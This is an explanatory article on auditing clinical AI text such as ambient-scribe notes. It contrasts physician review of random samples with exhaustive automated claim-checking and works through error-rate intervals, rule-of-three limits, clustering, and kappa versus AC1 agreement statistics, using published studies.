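# Checking clinical AI outputs: physician review of a sample compared with automated checking of every claim

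## The two ways of checking, and what each is for

Hospitals and clinics use language models to write clinical text such as visit notes, discharge summaries and answers to patients' questions. One familiar product, the ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note the clinician would otherwise type. The drafts contain errors, and hospitals, vendors and researchers look for them in two main ways. In a physician sample review, doctors judge a random sample of outputs (individual pieces of AI-produced text, such as a single note) and generalize the result to all of them. In an exhaustive automated audit, software checks every claim in every output against a source, usually the transcript of the visit or the patient's record. A claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own.

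### One note under both checks

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. The errors they verified include a paracetamol regimen written down at half the dose, physical examinations reported for telephone calls, and an answer about allergies missing from a note that recorded a prescription. An invented note of a telephone call can hold all three:

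> Sore throat and fever for two days. On examination, throat red. Impression: viral infection. Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily. Call back in three days if no better.

Suppose that during the call the patient said their throat looked red in the mirror, the doctor advised up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, and the patient mentioned a past reaction to penicillin. The note then records an examination that never took place, gives half the dose the doctor advised, and omits the penicillin reaction, so the next prescriber will not learn about it.

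Fox and colleagues sort errors into four classes taken from earlier scribe audits. The examination is an addition, the dose is a wrong output, and the penicillin is an omission; the fourth class is irrelevant or misplaced text. Of their 618 verified findings, 34% were wrong outputs, 29% additions, 23% omissions and 7% irrelevant or misplaced text, with the rest unclassified. Additions and wrong outputs both leave an unsupported claim in the note, meaning a statement the source does not back, while an omission leaves nothing in the note.

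If the clinic produces 10,000 notes in a month and physicians review 200 of them, the sore-throat note has a 2% chance of being reviewed. A physician who checks it against the transcript may well catch all three errors, and the note then counts as one faulty output in the sample of 200. If nobody reviews it, the errors stay in the record, but the estimate of the clinic's error rate is no less reliable.

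The software is certain to check this note. It splits the text into six claims and compares each with the transcript. If it works as intended, it flags the examination, which does not appear in the transcript, and the paracetamol claim, which does not match the two-tablet instruction. It does not check for penicillin, because the note makes no claim about it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe study, reports that language models perform close to chance when asked to spot missing content, and suggests this is because an omission gives them no text to examine. To catch the missing penicillin, the software would have to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

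### How a physician sample review works

The reviewers first define the population, for example every note that one scribe produced in one clinic in June. Their result applies only to that population. In Fox and colleagues' study, the share of notes with at least one verified error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across four sources of consultations, so the pooled figure of 31.3% describes only that study's mix of sources.

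The sample must next be drawn at random, with a known chance of selection for every output. Clinics easily depart from this. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe had drafted for them. The project team asked each physician to rate ten notes on each of two days, and most rated fewer. The physicians also rated notes from their own visits, typically a few hours afterwards. The pilot gave the hospital a quick view of what goes wrong, but nothing in its design shows that the 7,189 unrated notes resemble the rated ones.

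Reviewers should also work blind, without knowing what any other person or machine has concluded about the item. Fox and colleagues tried to do this by mixing verified errors with candidates that their software had rejected, and hiding which was which. Their two clinicians judged 45 of the 46 items to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues concede that this result could mean either that nearly all the flags are real or that clinicians who are asked to check flags accept them.

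A written standard defines what reviewers count as an error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a vendor-affiliated study, clinicians looked in the transcript for evidence for each sentence of a note, and looked in the note for each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Taylor and colleagues' survey defined an omission more loosely, as information that the physician would have included when writing the note unaided, so what counts as an omission varies with each doctor's habits.

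Doctors will disagree, so the protocol needs a rule for settling disputes. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two clinicians judged every sentence, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience resolved their disagreements. The final verdicts from such a process form the reference standard, the answers that everyone then treats as correct.

Finally, reviewers can use a sample to estimate the number of errors in the full set of claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) estimated how many wrong claims their automated checker had accepted. They gave a physician 100 accepted claims without the checker's verdicts, and the physician found five wrong. The researchers had included 11 of the 100 because a second model disputed them, so they weighted the disputed and undisputed claims by their true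 shares and estimated an error rate of 3.2%. The 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, was 0.7% to 6.7%. Across the 14,274 accepted claims, the 3.2% rate works out to about 450 wrong ones, with a range of 95 to 963, but the estimate doesn't identify which claims they are.

### How an exhaustive automated audit works

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is a typical automated check, designed for hospital discharge summaries. A language model splits the patient's record into facts, which are stored in a searchable database, and then splits the summary into simple claims. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, and an LLM judge (a language model asked to assess text) compares them with the claim and marks it as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one summary, the reason given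 for intubating a patient was worsening septic shock. The retrieved nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the judge marked the claim as not supported. The judge passed 27 of the 30 claims in that summary and gave a written explanation for each of the other three, which a clinician could follow up.

An exhaustive check examines every claim but can still miss errors. Masimov and colleagues' checker returned a verdict on every guideline claim in every answer, yet the wrong claims, estimated at 3.2%, were among those it had accepted.

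### Three aims

People check clinical AI for at least three reasons: to estimate an error rate, to find individual errors so that someone can correct them, and to show that the error rate is below some limit. Much confusion comes from using a result obtained for one of these purposes to serve another.

Industrial quality control has long distinguished between checking a sample and checking every item. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, traces sampling to the military testing of bullets in the Second World War, where testing every bullet would have left none to ship. An inspector draws a random sample from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot on the result. The handbook stresses that the purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Reading a clinical note does not destroy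 it, but NIST's other two reasons for sampling, the cost and time of inspecting everything, apply in full to physician review.

Physician review of a sample is designed to estimate the error rate. With a large enough sample, it can also show that the rate is below a given limit, but only if the whole interval around the estimate is below that limit. Masimov and colleagues estimated a rate of 3.2% with an upper bound of 6.7%, so their sample cannot show that the true rate is below 5%. Sampling is a very poor way to find individual errors, because a review of 200 notes out of 10,000 will on average include only 2% of the faulty ones.

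Automated checking, unlike physician review of a sample, is designed to find individual errors. It covers every output, and each flag points to a place in the text. The percentage of claims flagged includes false alarms and leaves out errors the software missed, so it isn't an error rate, though many readers will take it for one. To use it to estimate the error rate, or to judge whether that rate is within a limit, someone has to measure how often the software flags correct claims and how often it misses errors, which requires human verdicts.

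### The clinician's signature

In nearly every clinic that uses a scribe, there is also a separate check in which the treating clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology team's account of its scribe, holds the clinician fully responsible for what is signed. It describes a draft in which the Dutch word for plant care appeared in place of pantoprazole, a stomach medicine. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their tool safe as long as someone examined each note before submission.

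Sign-off covers every draft, as the audit does, and uses medical judgement, as the sample review does, but it is a correction step and produces no measurement. The closest thing to a record is the log of edits, which is hard to interpret. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, clinicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Some of those drafts may have been faultless and others barely read, and the log doesn't show which. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, a spread that probably reflects the physicians as much as the drafts.

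Careful sign-off also takes time the AI was meant to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small study of 24 cases, physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own writing, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

The meaning of an error rate therefore depends on whether the notes were checked before or after a clinician signed them. Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts and did not measure how many a signing clinician would have caught. A review of signed notes would measure the combined accuracy of the scribe and the clinician.

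### What counts as one error, and what counts as true

Two of the six claims in the sore-throat note are wrong, an error rate of 33%. If errors are counted by output instead, the whole note counts as one faulty output. The 33% does not include the missing penicillin reaction, because that omission is not one of the six claims.

Published error rates depend on the choice of denominator. Asgari and colleagues report unsupported content in 1.47% of sentences and omissions in 3.45%, but the first is a percentage of the 12,999 sentences in the notes and the second is a percentage of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. They counted 191 sentences with unsupported content and 1,712 omitted sentences, a ratio of about nine to one, whereas the ratio of the percentages is a little over two to one. If each of the 191 sentences was in a different note, unsupported content could have affected up to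 42% of the 450 notes.

Splitting text more finely also changes the denominator. Chung and colleagues divided the same set of summaries into 4,182 sentences or 9,108 claims. The error count depends on whether repeats are grouped. Fox and colleagues' 618 findings, which came from 177 of 565 notes, amount to about 265 distinct errors after grouping.

The source a claim is checked against matters as much as the unit being checked. The paracetamol claim is wrong when checked against the transcript, but it passes against general medical knowledge because 500 mg four times a day is an ordinary adult dose. It might also pass against the patient's record if an old entry lists that regimen. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which treats the record as true and complete, although records contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages that someone has copied forward. If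 a patient is new to the hospital and has a thin record, the system would label many accurate claims "not addressed".

Transcripts also have gaps. If the scribe supplies a name when none is audible, or turns "yesterday" into a calendar date, the transcript can't confirm the detail, though a connected patient record might have. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, their headline figure fell from 31.3% of notes to 24.8%.

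Masimov and colleagues checked claims against medical guidelines, which come in editions. Of the 606 claims their checker flagged, 37 followed a different edition of the guideline and 50 were correct according to another source. About one in seven flags therefore depended on which document the researchers had chosen to treat as correct.

### Measuring a checker

Researchers score a checker by comparing its flags with a reference standard. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 claims, 50 of which are real errors.

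| | Real error | Correct claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of real errors that the checker flags, is 80% (40 of 50). Specificity, the share of correct claims that it leaves unflagged, is 96% (912 of 950). Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real errors, is 51% (40 of 78). The checker flags 7.8% of claims when the true error rate is 5%, so the raw flag rate overstates the error rate by more than half.

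Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common errors are, so a larger share of the checker's flags are false when the scribe makes fewer errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 48 flags, of which about 8 (17%) would be real errors.

Studies often report agreement instead, either between a checker and physicians or between two physicians. In the table the checker and the reference standard agree on 952 claims, or 95.2%. Most of that is easy, because nearly all claims are correct. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, using the formula (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. They differ in e, as Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, set out:

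- For kappa, e comes from how often each rater uses each category. Here it is 0.078 × 0.05 + 0.922 × 0.95 = 0.880, and kappa is 0.60.
- For AC1, e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' error shares. Here q is 0.064, e is 0.120, and AC1 is 0.95.

The same thousand verdicts can therefore have a middling kappa and a near-perfect AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa falls when one category is rare, because expected chance agreement rises, while AC1 stays close to the raw percentage. They advise against grading AC1 with the verbal scale ("moderate", "substantial") that researchers use for kappa. Kappas from different studies are also hard to compare. Masimov and colleagues' two AI checkers agreed on 74.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.505, while Fox and colleagues' two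 AI reviewers, which rejected most of what they reviewed, agreed on 86.2% but had a lower kappa of 0.44.

AC1 can be high for a checker that misses every error, which matters for safety checks. If the checker in the table never flagged anything, it would agree with the reference standard on 95.0% of claims and its AC1 would still be 0.95, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be zero.

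## What a physician-reviewed sample can prove

This section assumes for now that physicians who review a sample never misjudge an output. In practice they do, but the arithmetic is easier to follow without their mistakes, and a sample can show only a limited amount even when every judgment is correct.

### What random selection guarantees

Suppose a clinic draws 456 of its 10,000 June notes at random, with each note equally likely to be chosen. If 5% of the 10,000 are faulty, the average error rate across all possible samples of that size is exactly 5%, which makes a sample's error rate an unbiased estimate. The error rate in the clinic's one sample will differ from 5%, but the clinic can calculate the typical size of the difference because it chose the notes at random.

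What a random sample can prove doesn't depend on how the AI fails. An AI scribe might make most of its errors in long consultations, with one regional accent, or after an unannounced software update. A random sample will, on average, include those notes in proportion to their numbers, whether or not anyone suspected a problem there.

A clinic is also better placed than people who test language models on benchmarks, because it can draw its sample at random from a list of real notes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for such testers, has to assume that the test questions came at random from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions.

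### Margins of error

For an error rate p in a random sample of n outputs, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) and the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Turned round, the formula gives the sample needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With an error rate near 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 456 outputs (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004). Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 1,825. A review of 200 notes has a margin of 3 points, so if ten of them were faulty, the clinic's estimated error rate would be between 2% and 8%.

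The total number of notes has little effect on a sample's margin of error. Drawing 456 notes from 10,000 instead of from an unlimited number reduces the margin only from 2.00 to 1.95 percentage points. A rule such as "review 2% of notes" is therefore a poor way to set the sample size. Under it, a practice that writes 1,000 notes would review 20 and a network that writes a million would review 20,000, although both need roughly the same number for the same precision.

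Rare errors take far more reviews to measure. A margin of 2 percentage points is useless for an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. Estimating that rate to within half its size (0.1% plus or minus 0.05 percentage points) would take more than 15,000 reviews.

Showing that a rate is below a limit is also harder than estimating the rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and the true rate is 4%. The clinic needs a margin of error of 1 percentage point to fit the whole confidence interval under the limit, which means reviewing about 1,475 outputs. Even then, the sample will show that the rate is below 5% only about half the time, because the estimate will be above 4% about as often as below it.

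*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing diagnostic models alongside clinicians, gives a more extreme example. The audit estimates how often the clinician and the model err on the same case. In the worked example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would err in only 0.71% of cases. A pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000. When the interval around the estimate includes the threshold, the site has to judge more cases or restrict the deployment.

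### When reviewers find no errors

A sample with no errors in it looks like the best possible result, and people often misread it. If the true error rate is p, one randomly drawn output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a clean sample unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

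(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. Taking logarithms gives an approximation that is easy to calculate mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

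| Clean outputs reviewed | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of missing every case of a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

So if reviewers find no faults in 50 notes, more than one note in 20 could still be faulty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has come to harm, but by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3%.

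The limit is an upper bound, so quoting it as an estimate would be a mistake. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and the result can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan a study. To show with 95% confidence that the scribe's error rate is below 1%, a clinic needs to review 299 notes and find no faulty ones. A single faulty note raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the clinic has to start again with a larger sample. Even an acceptable scribe is likely to fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean notes in a row.

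The same arithmetic shows how many outputs reviewers must read to have a good chance of seeing a rare error. If an error occurs in an average of 1 in 1,000 outputs, they must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 99% chance they must read 4,603, a number that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates for safety tests of language models. The largest test suite reviewed there had 2,100 items, too few for either probability. In the clinic with 10,000 notes a month, such an error would affect about ten notes, and reviewers who read 200 would miss all ten 82% of the time.

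### An interval from 100% to 100%

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) studied why language models that diagnose well from a complete case do worse when they have to ask for each piece of information. Part of the work relied on a model to rank the facts in each completed case by how useful they were for the diagnosis. Human reviewers audited the rankings for 100 cases and judged the top-ranked fact relevant in every one. Ling reports this as 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100%.

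Taken literally, the interval would mean that 100 cases have ruled out an irrelevant top choice in any future case. It comes from a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 cases at random from the 100 in the audit, putting each one back after drawing it, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the percentage for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The spread among the resampled sets is used to estimate the spread among real samples. But the reviewers found no errors in the 100 cases, so every resampled set also has none and there is no spread, even if errors exist in cases they didn't review.

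An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval after its inventors, is built on the probability of the result under each possible true rate. If 2% of top choices were irrelevant, an audit of 100 cases would still come out clean 13% of the time, so a clean audit can't rule out 2%. The usual two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%. The audit therefore supports a range from 96.4% to 100%, if its cases were independent random draws. (The rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side, hence the slightly lower limit of 3.0% in the table.)

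The bootstrap also understates how high the error rate could be when errors are scarce. Ling's reviewers found critical evidence missing from the top three facts in 1.0% of cases, with a bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 2.5%. For one case in 100, the exact interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. The bootstrap is more reliable for the study's main comparisons of diagnostic accuracy, because they involve 181 cases with many right and wrong answers in each group.

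Fox and colleagues reported a perfect score from an even smaller sample more carefully. A clinician upheld all 12 scribe errors in one of their check samples, and they gave the result as 100%, with an interval of 75.8% to 100%. That matches the Wilson interval, a common approximation that still has a sensible width when every verdict is the same.

Like the bootstrap, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero when the observed rate p is zero, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters by simulating 80,000 small test sets with known true rates. With 100 items per set, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider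 than necessary. Miller defends the textbook formula for large test sets, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for sets of thousands of items. For a safety limit, the exact interval seems worth its extra width, because its coverage never drops below the stated 95%.

### Claims from the same note

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, which is nearly true of randomly drawn notes but not of claims within a note. If the microphone cut out or the scribe confused two speakers, several claims in that note are likely to be wrong together, and reviewers learn less from each error after the first.

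Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size, it is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of claims per note and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on claims from the same note. Suppose physicians check 3,000 claims, 30 from each of 100 notes, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 3,000 claims provide about as much information as 1,220 independent claims. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if clustering is ignored. If all 3,000 claims were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.25% instead of 0.1%.

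Even a correlation of 0.05 between claims in the same note can substantially reduce the information in a sample when each note contains many claims. Reading longer notes doesn't help much, because with ρ at 0.05 each note can contribute the information of at most 20 independent claims, however many it contains. Reviewers learn more by spreading the same number of claims over more notes. Ten claims from each of 300 notes would provide as much information as about 2,070 independent claims, though opening 300 transcripts takes longer than opening 100.

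When clusters differ in size or ρ is unknown, the analyst can calculate a clustered standard error from the data, which adds a term for every pair of verdicts from the same cluster. Miller did this for three language-model tests whose questions come in groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions provided about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would have. On the other two tests the ratios were 1.88 and 1.10. The correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals from small samples were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

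Notes also cluster by physician. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the 356 rated notes came from 31 physicians. Notes from the same physician share that physician's way of speaking and dictating, so the pilot held less information than 356 notes from 356 physicians would have. Repeated drafts of one visit form a cluster too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Generating ten drafts from each of 50 recordings would show how much the scribe's output varies, but the sample would still cover only 50 visits.

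### Subgroups

A clinic with an overall error rate of 5% could have a rate of 2% in cardiology and 15% in consultations held through an interpreter. To detect such differences, the clinic needs to estimate each group's rate from a separate sample. If it wants a margin of 2 points for every group, it needs 456 notes per specialty, or 4,560 reviews for ten specialties. Splitting each specialty by three languages, with the same margin for each combination, raises the total to 13,680.

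If the clinic instead divides a single sample of 456 notes among ten specialties, each gets about 46 notes and a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. Even if every specialty has a true error rate of 5%, there is a 56% probability that at least one of the ten will, by chance, show five or more faulty notes out of 46, an apparent error rate of about 11% or higher.

Even moderately large subgroups can be too small to show whether their error rates differ. In *Import What You Need* (2026), a study of adding outside medical knowledge to patient-record models, two physicians reviewed 240 templates of medical knowledge, 120 for common diagnoses and 120 for rare ones. They found major errors in one template for common diagnoses (0.8%) and three for rare diagnoses (2.5%). The exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.02% to 4.6% for the common group and 0.5% to 7.1% for the rare group. If both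 groups had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur 62% of the time, so the major errors alone can't establish a difference. The difference may well be real, since the rare group also did worse on the other three criteria.

A clinic can decide in advance to sample more heavily from the groups it worries about, as long as it weights the results when it combines them. It still needs enough reviews in each group it wants to report on separately.

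### Why a sample expires

A random sample describes only the outputs the clinic drew it from. If the vendor then replaces the language model or edits the prompt, the next month's notes come from a different system and had no chance of being selected. The old estimate might still be close for those notes, but its margin of error doesn't apply to them.

It also matters whether the system was changed after the review. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a mathematical paper on auditing software that preselects items from a large collection, hold only if the sampling design was declared and the system was fixed before anyone saw the reviewers' verdicts. If a team finds 20 faulty notes, adjusts the prompt until all 20 come out right and then reports the improved score on the same sample, it has broken the second condition. The prompt has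 been fitted to those notes, so the team needs a fresh sample to measure how it does on others.

The difference between the old and new versions' error rates is harder to measure than either rate alone. With 456 notes from each version and error rates near 5%, the margin of error on the difference is 2.8 percentage points, so an update that raised the rate from 5% to 7% could easily go unnoticed. Miller recommends running both versions on the same items and analyzing the differences item by item, because whatever makes an item hard affects both versions. A clinic could do this if it keeps its recordings. If the verdicts on the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would fall to 2.0 points with no extra recordings.

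### An audit designed as a clinical trial

The cancer registry of British Columbia has applied much of this theory. It receives the province's pathology reports and must decide which ones describe tumours that belong in its database. Rule-based software used to make the first selection. It passed on about 127,000 reports a year, including some 38,000 false alarms that staff had to remove by hand. The registry trained a language model to take over this task. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) describe how they checked the model.

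Subject-matter experts classified a random sample of the reports that the rule-based software had selected. They had up to one minute per report and used an interface that hid all earlier decisions, similar to the blinding in a single-blind trial. The model classified the same reports separately.

The statistical design is an equivalence trial. It starts by assuming that the model's accuracy differs from the experts' by at least some margin δ, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy must lie between −δ and +δ. An ordinary significance test instead starts by assuming that the model and the experts perform equally well, which a small sample will rarely disprove. If an auditor treated the lack of disproof as a pass, smaller samples would make it easier for a model to pass.

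Gondara and colleagues calculated the sample size as

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p(1 − p)

They set δ at 2 points and the experts' accuracy p at 98%. z₁ limits the risk of passing a model that should fail, and z₂ limits the risk of failing one that should pass. Both are 1.96, for a significance level of 5% and a power of 97.5%. The formula then gives a sample of 1,506 reports, which would take about 25 hours to read at a minute each. They argue that equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials designed to show superiority, but whether that holds depends entirely on the margin. With δ at 1 point, the formula gives about 6,020 reports.

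The model failed its first audit. It had correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 90% of the false alarms on held-out test data, but only 85% and 70% in production. The team traced the failure to training data to which they had added extra examples of unusual non-reportable tumours, and to an overcomplicated model with cut-offs tuned to that unrepresentative mix. They retrained a simpler pair of models on 40,000 randomly selected reports, and the new system passed a repeat audit.

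A much smaller sample would have revealed the first failure. If experts had reviewed 100 reportable tumours and the model had classified 85 correctly, the exact confidence interval would have been roughly 77% to 91%, far below the expected 98%. Most of the 1,506 reviews are needed to show that a good model is accurate enough.

The experts serve as both the model's comparison group and the gold standard, so it's unclear what their own 98% accuracy was measured against. The sample contains only reports that the rule-based software had already selected, so the audit provides no information about tumours the software missed. The experts also gave one yes-or-no verdict per report, whereas checking a visit note means judging dozens of claims and looking for omissions.

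Because experts have little time, the registry now splits the sample into twelve parts and reviews one each month, about 126 reports. One month's reports are enough to reveal a collapse like the first one but far too few to demonstrate equivalence, which requires the full year's sample. Combining the months is meaningful only if the model stays the same all year. If the registry retrained it at the end of June, the 753 reports from the second half of the year could support a margin of 2.8 points, but not the 2 points that the audit was designed to prove.

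## How far physicians agree, and what their review costs

Two physicians who check the same text against the same record often reach different verdicts, and the margins of error in the previous section don't account for this disagreement. The most detailed measurements of it come from the VeriFact study, in which Chung and colleagues used human reviewers to build a reference standard for their automated checker.

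### Three clinicians on every statement

The team took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one from the original discharge summary and one that a language model had written from the notes. The team split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into simple claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians each reviewed 12 randomly assigned patients, so that three of them labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. "Not supported" included statements that the record only partly backed. The clinicians saw one statement at a time, did not know whether a person or a model had written it, and could search the patient's notes as a PDF.

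The 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours producing 39,870 labels, or about 65 hours per clinician and 2.4 minutes per label. All of them co-wrote the study, so they were probably more motivated than reviewers assigned by a hospital. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's current release, has 13,070 statements, but the agreement figures below cover the original 13,290. Each cell gives the percentage agreement, with AC1 in brackets.

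| Statements included | AI-written claims | AI-written sentences | Human-written claims | Human-written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% (0.88) | 84.7% (0.83) | 73.3% (0.64) | 66.6% (0.52) |
| At least one "not supported" label | 34.0% (0.09) | 31.4% (0.06) | 33.2% (0.02) | 32.1% (0.00) |
| At least one "not addressed" label | 31.1% (0.03) | 30.8% (0.02) | 45.7% (0.25) | 50.7% (0.34) |

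The clinicians agreed less about the human-written text, partly because its authors had information missing from the database, such as notes from other wards and conversations at the bedside. Sentences were harder to label than claims because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one but gets a single label. Also, 19.8% of the human-written sentences were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to be true or false.

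### When one clinician marks an error

Part of the drop from 88.5% agreement in the first row to 34% in the second comes from how agreement was calculated and which statements were selected. Chung and colleagues averaged agreement over all pairs of clinicians. Three clinicians form three pairs, so a unanimous verdict counts as 100%, a two-to-one split as 33%, and three different labels as 0%. The second row includes only statements with at least one "not supported" label, which excludes every statement that all three clinicians called supported. Those statements accounted for most of the agreement.

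Even excellent reviewers would show lower agreement when it is measured only on claims that at least one of them flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and three clinicians, working independently, each flag 95% of the wrong claims and 1% of the correct ones. The average agreement between any two of them would be 97.6% over all 1,000 claims, but only 70% over the roughly 78 claims that at least one of the three flagged.

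The VeriFact clinicians' 34% is far below that, and is almost exactly what two-to-one splits alone would produce. It doesn't reveal who was in the minority, because one clinician marking an error against two who don't gives the same 33% as two against one. The three-way splits help to narrow it down. A statement with three different labels must have one "not supported" among them, so all 478 three-way splits belong to the 3,402 statements with at least one such label. They make up a share t of 14%. If u is the share on which all three clinicians chose "not supported", then

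agreement = u + (1 − u − t) / 3

The four agreement figures in the second row run from 31.4% to 34.0%, which puts u between about 4% and 8%. When one clinician called a statement unsupported, the other two rarely both agreed. Suppose, as a crude assumption, that every clinician had the same chance of applying the label to each of these statements. Unanimity this low would then mean that only one clinician had marked each of a little over half of the statements without a three-way split, so a lone objection would be the most likely pattern.

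In 478 cases, the three clinicians gave three different verdicts on a claim. Two further physicians reviewed these cases, and a third joined them to reach a consensus where they differed. In roughly 2,700 other cases, the clinicians split two to one, and the study took the majority verdict without discussion. If one clinician had found the only nursing note that contradicted a claim and the other two had missed it, the study would have recorded the claim as supported.

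### Why rare errors pull kappa and AC1 apart

Chung and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa gives odd results when one label dominates, but AC1 has the opposite weakness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which clinicians and an AI judge disagree on 10 of 100 notes, five in each direction. The table below applies the same idea to two physicians and varies only how often both call a note unsafe.

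| Both say unsafe | Only one says unsafe | Both say safe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | If one says unsafe, chance the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 15 | 10 | 75 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

AC1 is highest in the last row, even though the physicians never agree that a note is unsafe. As unsafe notes become rare, the chance agreement subtracted in kappa approaches 100%, while the amount subtracted in AC1 approaches zero. Agreement that ordinary notes are safe therefore adds almost nothing to kappa but counts almost fully toward AC1.

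AC1 can even rank a worse judge above a better one. In another example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, five of 100 notes are unsafe. One judge misses all five and raises no false alarms, while another catches all five and raises five false alarms, so both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Working through the formulas gives the first judge a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.95, and the second a kappa of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.94.

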